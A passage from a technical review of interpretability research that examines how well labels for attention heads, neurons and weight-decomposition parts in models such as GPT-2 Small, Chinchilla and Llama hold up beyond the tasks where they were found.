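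They tested the idea with altered prompts and no autoencoder. In one set, they changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then inserted the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name into the original prompts. About 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained. From a label such as "signals the position of the repeated name", one would expect the change of one word to have less effect than the new names and added text, but it had more.

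The same researchers looked at how head 8.6 uses this signal to direct name mover 9.9. When the repeated name comes after "and", as in "Mary and John … John", the signal lowers 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which fits the label "S-inhibition". When the repeated name comes before "and", as in "John and Mary … John", the signal raises 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which is now the right answer. So on half of the standard prompts, part of what head 8.6 does is promote the indirect object. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in the attention scores the researchers examined, so these features explain much of the connection but not all of it.

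Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result by a different method. Whenever a head attended to a token, they split the outputs of earlier components into the directions that the head's QK weights respond to. They then removed the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention fell below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" that caused the attention. Repeating this back towards the input gives a circuit for a single prompt.

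In GPT-2 Small, these circuits formed two clear groups based on the order of the names, regardless of the sentence's wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. The two GPT-2 groups shared many signals, but the signals reaching name mover 9.9 at the final token pointed in partly opposite directions.

For "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a feature to "Kelly" that is described as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 responds to that feature. When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that fit their strongest examples better than it fit random examples. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

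They also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on the multilingual model mGPT. The components were largely the same across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. "Name mover" still describes well what head 9.9 does once it attends to a name, but the reason it attends to that name changes with word order. This is consistent with McDougall's failure to find a simple rule for the name movers' attention.

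### Multiple-choice questions with different labels

The tests with altered IOI prompts used a small model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar tests on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. The model was given multiple-choice questions on six topics it handles well, with options labelled A to D. The 45 components with the largest direct effects on the answer included several "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its logit.

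To find out what determines where these heads attend, the researchers reduced the parts of the queries and keys that vary between questions to three dimensions, with no loss of performance. In the strongest head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the right answer. This suggested that the head follows a general rule, "attend to the Nth item in a list", with earlier components supplying N.

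To test the rule, they changed the prompts and measured how well the three-dimensional version of the heads could still move the model towards a chosen answer:

- New separators between the options, or no introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly at the task, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

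The rule is therefore partly right. With random letters, the queries and keys had roughly the same directions as before but smaller magnitudes, as if the heads responded more weakly to the second item in a list when its label wasn't "B". Lieberum and colleagues think the heads combine a general feature for position in a list with a more specific one for the familiar letters. The failure with numbers seemed to come from the QK circuit. In informal checks, the information at the number labels looked intact, but the heads barely attended to it.

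"Correct letter head" is too broad if it covers every letter equally and too narrow if it means only A to D. Lieberum and colleagues tried writing the rule as a short program, with a variable for each item's number in the list. They found that the variable names suggested more generality than the heads have. A name like "item number" implies that it doesn't matter how the item is labeled, and the program omits the fact that the heads respond less to "P" than to "D" and hardly at all to "4". They concluded that short descriptions may be good enough to explain a circuit as a whole, but that detailed predictions probably require the weights themselves.

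They also limited their claims to the prompts they had tested. The model used the same heads to answer artificial questions that required no knowledge, only matching an option to a given word, so the label has some support beyond the original benchmark. But the researchers had no evidence about what the heads do in ordinary text. Such evidence could greatly change how the heads are described, since the Haiku answer selection head's multiple-choice role looked like a complete description until researchers examined other kinds of text.

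## Labels for neurons

A neuron is simpler than a head because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that changes with the text. A label can therefore describe which texts activate the neuron or how its output affects the prediction.

Researchers label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, listing the tokens whose logits it raises, or removing it and checking what the model can no longer do. Each method can produce a label that holds only for one dataset or task.

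### One direction per neuron

Suppose a neuron activates on both French text and legal text. Its output points in the same direction in both cases, though the length may differ. To tell French from law, a later component that reads this output also has to read other neurons that respond to only one of them. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition. A head's output can point in many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 Small), so a head with two jobs can write each result in a different direction, which lets later components tell them apart. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, although Luger's team hasn't determined whether this is true of their line width head.

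The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* uses a narrower definition of superposition, which requires more features than there are neurons or dimensions to hold them. It lists three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, a layer's features don't line up with its neurons. If two neurons have activations $a+b$ and $a-b$, both respond to features $a$ and $b$, but a later component can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the activations. This isn't superposition under the essay's definition because there are only two features for two neurons.

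The disagreement is mostly about the word. In the example with $a$ and $b$, too, neither neuron's output identifies a feature without the other's. A label for a head can list a separate output for each of its jobs, but a polysemantic neuron has one output for all its jobs, and what that output means depends on which other neurons are active.

### The texts that activate a neuron most

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about the first method. BERT is an older Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number in the final layer as a neuron. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

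For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear and consistent label for the neuron, but the label would have been different for each dataset.

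To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples (80%), but in only 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). The patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

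The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets (82%) for random directions, which mix all 768 numbers. So a shared theme among a neuron's top examples isn't evidence that the neuron is a special unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, where nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along almost any direction within one dataset will therefore have something in common.

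These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final state, not neurons in an MLP layer, so the figure of 2.5 may not apply to the neurons that circuit researchers label. The problem with the method does apply to them, because top examples from one dataset can't show what a neuron responds to in other data.

### Explanations written by a language model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, too many for people to label by reading examples. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw passages with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only that explanation, it guessed the neuron's activations in a set of passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

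OpenAI reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a looser standard, by which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. OpenAI acknowledges that the explanations describe correlations and leave out how a neuron affects later components. A neuron that activates on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and it would get the same label in either case.

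A high score can also hide errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so only the random ones can expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is

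$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. To find false positives, where an explanation wrongly predicts activation, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the explanation, in order to find activations it had missed.

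The neurons activated on 64% of the words that the explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The recall figure may understate how well the explanations fit, because the test counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. The precision figure is stronger evidence against the explanations, since the test words were ordinary examples of what they described.

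Even among these explanations, those with higher GPT-4 scores didn't do better on the new test (correlation −0.1). All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the score separates good explanations from very bad ones.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. If a set of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks they tested covered numbers, verb tense, time expressions and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as random neurons, except for numbers, where they changed them more often. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words changed the answers much more often on every task.

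No single neuron could change the model's answer in any task. This is good evidence against using these explanations to choose which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the labels are false, because a neuron can help represent a concept without representing it alone.

### Separate labels for input and output

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) treats the GPT-4 study as the starting point for later work on automated descriptions. Some of that work still covers only what activates a neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, had crowdworkers judge descriptions of neurons in image models but leaves descriptions of a neuron's output to other methods.

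*ADAG* (2026) gives each cluster of neurons two descriptions, one of the tokens that activate it and one of the tokens it promotes or suppresses. To test the second, a language model uses it to predict the cluster's effect on possible continuations, on a scale from −10 to 10. The method then compresses both descriptions into a label of one to three words, and its instructions ban vague words such as "recall", "response" and "focus". Either description can be wrong while the other is right, much like descriptions of a head's QK and OV circuits, but the short label doesn't show which one is wrong.

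Another method, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), derives descriptions from a neuron's weights, so they don't depend on a choice of texts. One of its tests still does, because a judge picks the better of two descriptions after seeing a passage that strongly activates the neuron. A description may list several themes and should win if any one of them fits, with no penalty for the others. This is fair to polysemantic neurons, but it also lets a description gain by listing themes the neuron doesn't respond to.

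### Knowledge neurons

The third method starts from an ability, such as recalling a fact, and looks for the neurons responsible for it. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a fact like "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They looked for neurons with a large estimated effect on the right answer across many wordings of the fact. Setting those neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and left other words mostly unaffected.

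Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which BERT has to match a noun with either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). One neuron appeared in all the noun pairs with "these" or "those", and another appeared in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for the opposite number. By the original reasoning, these would be knowledge neurons for plural and singular.

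Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which the search hadn't used. A label like "plural" therefore has some support beyond the four original words. But suppression also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. The neuron's effect seems to depend more on which words tend to occur together than on grammar.

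Suppressing the neurons also had a small effect, overturning at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. An earlier evaluation of the same editing method on facts had found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

Part of their argument is about what "knowledge" should imply, and here they examined ROME, a different editing method that changes MLP weights. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. ROME worked at least 96% of the time when the prompt used the same wording as the edit.

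The grammar experiment is more useful for judging labels. It shows that the search finds neurons that shift the probability of certain words, whatever makes those words correct, and that the label "knowledge" came from testing the search on facts. The procedure also partly produces the claim that each fact depends on a handful of neurons, because in Niu's version the researchers adjust the threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remain.

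### Neurons that matter only together

Neurons may have a role even if suppressing one or two of them has little effect, because others may do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a clear case of this in Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which neurons mattered most to the next token on ten million prompts, linked neurons that mattered on the same prompts unusually often, and divided the resulting network into groups.

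One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". To test this label, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had seemed important on them. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions a great deal, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. When they instead removed all the neurons in those layers except these six and four others that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, the median was only 0.053. Conversely, of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

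The researchers then removed the six neurons in every possible combination on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers still switched off.

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest one, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would have labeled none of them, because removing even the strongest has almost no effect. Yet that neuron performs most of the group's function when it is the only one left. Other groups don't have this redundancy. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

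The search produced thousands of groups. At least one group could account for what the neurons in one or more layers contributed on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, so most predictions still lack this kind of explanation. The "an" label has unusually good support because its boundary is easy to state. A language model wrote the descriptions of the other groups, and Shilov and colleagues warn that these descriptions may be inaccurate or too broad. Each run of the search also puts a neuron in only one group, although the neuron may work in several.

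In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that many researchers had turned to instead, which is another reason to keep labelling neurons.

### Neurons shared between tasks

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* how a label can be too narrow even when the evidence for it is causal. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not count around a circle of twelve months, as one might guess.

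The researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 that write in the directions the model uses for the answer. They found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays, 26 for hours and 28 for plain addition. All the month, weekday and hour neurons, except one hour neuron, were also in the addition set. Setting the 28 addition neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

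Someone who had studied only the first task could have called the 16 neurons "month neurons" and confirmed the label by ablation. A list of the tokens they promote could have been just as misleading. When the researchers moved the internal result of the August question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, and the probability of a month never rose. Later layers determine whether the same output leads to "14" or "February".

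The neurons can also be described more precisely than "addition". They fall into clusters whose responses repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to 06:00 and 16:00, and another responds when one number is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. These descriptions hold across all four tasks, although all four involve adding two numbers.

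Studies that only count shared neurons provide much weaker evidence. *SelectInfer* (2026) compared the 40% of neurons most active on each task and found an overlap of 24–26% between tasks, compared with 58.6–69.5% between batches of prompts from the same task. It concludes that each task uses some neurons shared with other tasks and some of its own. But two random sets of 40% would share about 16% of all neurons and together include 64%, which gives a Jaccard index (shared neurons divided by neurons in either set) of 25%. If the study used that index, the overlap between tasks is about what chance would produce.

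*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were shared between tasks, about ten times the overlap expected between two random sets. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons selected for a test of everyday physical reasoning had almost no overlap with those for the other tasks. The paper does not show whether a shared neuron does the same thing in each task.

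The choice of comparison also matters for "language-specific neurons". *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that the neurons selected for related languages overlap, as with Indonesian and Malay, or Chinese and Japanese. A neuron that looks specific to Indonesian when the only other language tested is French might not look specific if Malay were tested too.

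### Entropy neurons

Some neurons have a label that doesn't mention any topic, word or task. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the final layer that rarely change which token is most likely but do change the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

These neurons looked odd at first because their output weights are large but hardly affect any particular logit. Listing the tokens they promote would reveal almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues traced their effect to the normalisation step before the logits, which the formulas at the start left out. Apart from a constant factor and some details, the logits are

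$$W_U\, \frac{x + n\,w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert x + n\,w_{\text{out}} \rVert} \;\approx\; \frac{W_U\, x}{\lVert x + n\,w_{\text{out}} \rVert},$$

where $n$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the fixed vector that it scales. The approximation holds because $W_U$ almost completely ignores the direction $w_{\text{out}}$. The neuron makes the vector longer, and normalisation then shrinks all the logits together. Suppose the vector has length 100 and the neuron adds 75 at a right angle to it. The new length is 125, so every logit falls to 0.8 of its value. A lead of 2 over the next token becomes 1.6, and the odds fall from 7.4 to 5.0, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

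To test this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the scaling held fixed. Holding the scaling fixed removed much of the replacement's effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, and nearly all of it for some of them, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 Medium with and without normalisation, and concluded that entropy neurons work through the scaling.

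"Entropy neuron" is about as close to an intrinsic label as neurons have come. The main evidence for it is in the weights, which don't depend on the prompt, and the effect follows whenever the neuron is active. But the label describes only the neuron's output, not which texts activate it, and the effect depends on the normalisation step that comes afterwards. One early criterion also failed to generalise. Researchers had identified entropy neurons in GPT-2 partly by their large output weights, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that those in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons.

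Tighidet and colleagues also propose that entropy neurons have a more specific role, which is to keep the model from copying false statements in the prompt. They used prompts like "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced the entropy neurons' activations with averages. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. Among answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

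The evidence for this role is thin, since the neurons hardly affected whether the model gave the answer it learned in training or the one stated in the prompt. The general label implies this result, because scaling all the logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks highest. The few switches between answers presumably come from the neurons' small remaining effects on individual logits.

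## Labels for parts of heads and groups of heads

The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has at least three jobs. No short label describes the whole head, but each job might have its own accurate label. Some researchers conclude that labels fail because they are applied to the wrong unit. Engineers divided the transformer into heads before training began, and there is no obvious reason why training would put exactly one computation in each. A head may perform several computations, or only part of one that is spread across several heads.

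### Singular directions

Any weight matrix equals a sum of simpler matrices, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes along another. The standard way to find such a sum is singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T.$$

If $W$ is a head's OV matrix, the $k$-th term multiplies how far the input extends along $v_k$ by the strength $\sigma_k$, and adds that much of $u_k$ to the output. With a strength of 3, an input that extends 2 units along $v_k$ adds 6 units of $u_k$. In a QK matrix, each term changes the attention score by an amount that depends on how far the query position extends along $u_k$ and the key position along $v_k$. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_k$. A QK matrix in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms.

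Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used this method to look for separate functions inside the heads of GPT-2 Small. They gave each term a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks on one task at a time. The training kept the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. On IOI, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. Performance was less well preserved on the greater-than task, where keeping about 5% of the directions gave an exact-match rate of only 33%.

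They then examined the directions with high masks in head 9.6, one of the three name movers:

| Direction | Proposed role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | Separates entities from actions | "Jerry" +2.87, "Mary" +2.78; "went" −4.33, "gave" −4.17 |
| 28th | Marks salient entities | "Kevin" 5.22 at first mention, 2.07 later |
| 1st | Detects the start of a sequence | First token 20 to 25 times as high as later tokens |

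The strongest direction in this "name mover" is therefore unrelated to names, and name mover 10.0 has a similar direction.

These labels have much the same weakness as the original. In the IOI sentences used as examples, the entities are capitalised first names and the actions are a few verbs from the templates, so "names versus verbs" or "capitalised versus lower-case" would fit as well as "entities versus actions". Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully shown what each direction causes, and that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match real functions. The directions are at right angles because the mathematics requires it, so the method would mix together two functions that use overlapping directions. Their causal evidence is better for a pronoun task, where changing the strength of certain directions switched the model's prediction between "he"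 and "she" every time.

### The catalogue of named heads

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* also uses singular directions, partly as an alternative to lists of separate head names. It criticises these lists for being like an ever-growing dictionary that doesn't show how heads are related or how they developed.

The criticism is fair, because readers can't tell from the names alone how similar two behaviors are. Head 9.9 is called a "name mover" in one circuit and a "letter mover" in another, although it does something similar in both. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both called "induction heads", but one needs a much longer match than the other.

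One of the paper's two proposed remedies is to have a language model label each head's strongest singular directions, which lets a head have several labels. In head 25 of layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, one query direction responds to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. In a sentence about Halloween, this head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting that pair's strength to zero weakened the attention. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases such as "from [place]" and to abbreviations such as "NY", so the label "holiday head" would have been incomplete.

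Many directions scored zero when the researchers used the labels to predict which texts activate them. High scores are not conclusive either. The paper cites evidence that automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random directions, so it relies on ablation instead.

The other remedy is to give each head a position in a continuous space, based on its strongest query and key directions. Heads that are close together should then attend in similar ways. Across all 130,816 pairs of the model's 512 heads, closer heads did tend to attend more similarly, but the correlation was slight. With that many pairs, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant. Each head is also still a single point, which is a poor way to represent a head with several jobs.

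### Behaviours spread over several heads

Splitting heads one at a time can't reveal a computation that several heads share. Parameter decomposition can, because it starts from the weights of a whole layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. Their method has four main elements:

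1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts that each have one reading and one writing direction. The parts can outnumber the matrix's rows and needn't be at right angles.
2. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each token.
3. Training switches the other parts off, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. It penalises any change in the model's predictions.
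4. Training also penalises the number of parts needed.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token.

The query matrix of a layer contains the query weights of all its heads, and the same is true of the key matrix. One part can therefore contribute to several heads. If $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the reading directions of a query part and a key part, together they add

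$$(x_i^T v_c)\; s^{h}_{cc'}(i-j)\; (v_{c'}^T x_j)$$

to the attention score of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$. The first and last factors are the same for every head. Only the middle one depends on the head, and it also depends on the distance between the two positions. Bushnaq and colleagues used this formula to study three behaviours in the model's second attention layer, which they call layer 1.

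The first was attention to the previous token. Head 1.1 gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token, so earlier researchers would have called it a previous token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and one pair of parts seems responsible in all of them. Both parts are active on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no visible effect. The heads seem to differ in what information they carry from those tokens, although the evidence is weak.

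The second behaviour was attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. It uses the same query part with a different key part, which is active on 16% of tokens. Some heads attend to such tokens a few positions back, while head 1.4 attends to them over much longer distances. Because the query part serves both behaviours, "previous token part" would be a bad label for it, and a label for either behaviour has to apply to the query and key parts together.

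The third behaviour links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". One query part responds to the verbs. One key part responds to "it", and another responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". This behaviour occurs mostly in head 1.3 and to a lesser extent in head 1.5, so a label for head 1.3 would cover more of it than a label for head 1.1 would cover of the first behaviour. The behaviour does not strictly follow the grammar, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

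A label based on the texts that activate a part can also mislead about when that part matters. The query part, for example, responds strongly to "is" in "she is", but it usually doesn't matter there because no matching key is present.

The decomposition is not fully reliable even in this small model. When the researchers searched briefly for a damaging way to switch off supposedly unneeded parts, the predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83. A search sixteen times as long raised this to 40.2. Some parts classed as unneeded must therefore affect the output in certain combinations.

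### Copying in many pieces

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and learn new units that reproduce what an attention layer does. The sparse autoencoders in the survey of GPT-2 Small work this way, and each of their features can draw on several heads.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes low-rank sparse attention, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few of these heads are active at a time, and each can write in only one direction. The paper reports cleaner and more specific versions of induction heads and of successor heads, which map an item in an ordered series to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday. It also reports a family of small heads in Llama-3.1-8B that each perform one elementary arithmetic operation.

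However, copying requires more than one output direction, because a head that copies names has to write different vectors for "Mary" and "John". If each unit can write in only one direction, copying has to be split into units such as "copy Mary" and "copy John". Each label could be accurate, but together they would leave out the general rule. "Copy suppression" is a useful label for head 10.7 because it covers most of the vocabulary.

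If Luger and colleagues are right that the Haiku answer selection head has one broad function, a method that separates units by feature would also make that function look like several. The method would suit the line width head, whose functions do seem unrelated.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more general objection, based on feature splitting. When researchers give a sparse method more units, it often replaces a broad unit with several narrow ones. In the extreme, it could have one unit for every training example and explain nothing.

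Their own method discourages this by requiring that the model still work when unneeded parts are switched back on. Suppose a computation copies any vector in a plane. Two parts at right angles can do this exactly. A splitting method might instead use eight parts, spaced evenly through half a circle, and activate only the one closest to the input. That looks efficient, because each input needs only one part. But with all eight switched on, the output would be

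$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} d_k d_k^T x = 4x,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of part $k$. This is four times too large, so training would penalise the split.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, it grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting in the small model.

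It still splits copying into separate parts, though. Each part writes in only one direction, so copying in a plane takes two parts, and a head's full copying operation may take dozens. Bushnaq and colleagues have a step that groups parts the model needs at the same positions, but they rarely used it. That step also can't join the query and key parts of an induction head if the model needs them at different positions.

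### The IOI heads in smaller parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a different parameter decomposition to GPT-2 Small. They linked each part of a weight matrix to a feature of the residual stream, and the part is active only when its feature is. During training, they also checked each matrix's output directly, whereas Bushnaq's team checked the model's final predictions. They split 72 matrices into 442,368 parts and used the parts to re-examine the IOI circuit on a single prompt, the one about Mary, John and the store.

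| Head | Label in the IOI circuit | Parts that mattered on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head | Attention from a part for "John"; output from a part for repeated names and tokens |
| 4.11 | Previous token head | Attention from general parts, and from parts for names and for words that follow names |
| 5.5 | Induction head | Query part for names; key part for words that follow names |
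| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | Key part for names and pronouns, stronger on repeats; output parts for male and female pronouns and for an upcoming name |
| 9.6 | Name mover head | Value part for "female"; output parts that favor female names over male ones |

The parts for heads 3.0 and 5.5 have some support beyond this prompt. On sequences of random tokens, the output part from head 3.0 responded to repeats more strongly than any other part that reads mainly from that head. The output part from head 5.5 ranked among the five best for induction.

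The result for head 4.11 is less expected, because its label mentions only position and the head attends to the previous token even in random text. Removing the name-related parts reduced its attention from "went" to "John" more than removing the general parts did. The label therefore predicts where the head attends but leaves out part of the reason.

Cao and colleagues found no part of head 9.6 that was specific to "Mary". The value part with the largest effect on the answer represents "female", and its strongest effect is to suppress a prediction that the next word is a man's name. The prompt contains one woman and one man, so gender is enough to tell the answers apart. The researchers also ranked parts by their effect on the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", which favors any part that separates women from men. The result therefore doesn't show that the name mover moves only the gender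 of names.

The original copy score counts against that conclusion, because head 9.6 couldn't have reproduced individual names so reliably from gender alone. The information about "Mary" is probably spread over several parts, or mixed into broader ones. A prompt with two women's names would help settle this, because the "female" part would then favor neither name.

Cao and colleagues list the missing "Mary" part as a limitation. They also found no part of head 5.5 for "the word after John", and suggest that using more parts might reveal finer ones. But they found many similar parts for words that follow names, only a few of which mattered. They suspect feature splitting, so the decomposition may be too fine here even though it may be too coarse to isolate "the word after John".

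They compared their method with that of Bushnaq's team by showing a language model four passages that activate one part and one that activates another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For one weight matrix in each of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, it succeeded 62% and 57% of the time with the new method but only 20% and 22% with the older one, about the 20% expected from guessing. The new method leaves out the requirement that protects against feature splitting, because adding it to a closely related method made the results worse. The method with the best protection against splitting has so far given readable parts only in small models.

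### What would show that smaller units transfer better

Labeling smaller units doesn't remove the dependence on a task, but it changes which step the task affects. The masks for head 9.6 came from IOI prompts, so the task influenced which directions seemed worth naming. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model without choosing a task, but they still had to choose a body of text, penalties for using too many parts, and examples from which to write labels. Those labels can also be wrong; the automatic ones did not show that two query parts respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text.

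Task dependence returns when researchers use the parts to explain a particular prediction. Bushnaq's model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". A search for the fewest parts that preserve this answer found six, which form two pathways. With only these active, the probability rose to 0.895. But when the researchers switched other parts back on in the most damaging combination they found, it fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against such combinations kept 150 parts. Like the isolated IOI circuit on altered prompts, the six-part explanation looked better than the full model because it left out parts that favor other words.

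To show that labels for parts transfer better than labels for heads, researchers would have to write both kinds of label from the same texts, then use them to predict attention and output on different texts. Bushnaq's and Cao's teams mainly compare their parts with parts from other decompositions, not with labels for whole heads. IOI sentences, acronyms and computer code would make a good set of texts, because several GPT-2 Small heads already have labels from the first two. The comparison should also include random splits of the same heads, since people and language models can both find themes in random directions.

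The comparison would also have to account for the number of labels. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, while Cao's decomposition has more than 3,000 parts per head, counting those that belong to MLP layers. A description that long can fit many more cases without containing a better rule. Researchers could limit both sets of labels to the same total length, or count how many new labels each set needs when the task changes. If the existing labels for parts still worked where the head labels needed exceptions, the parts would be the better units to label.

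## How to word a label and test it

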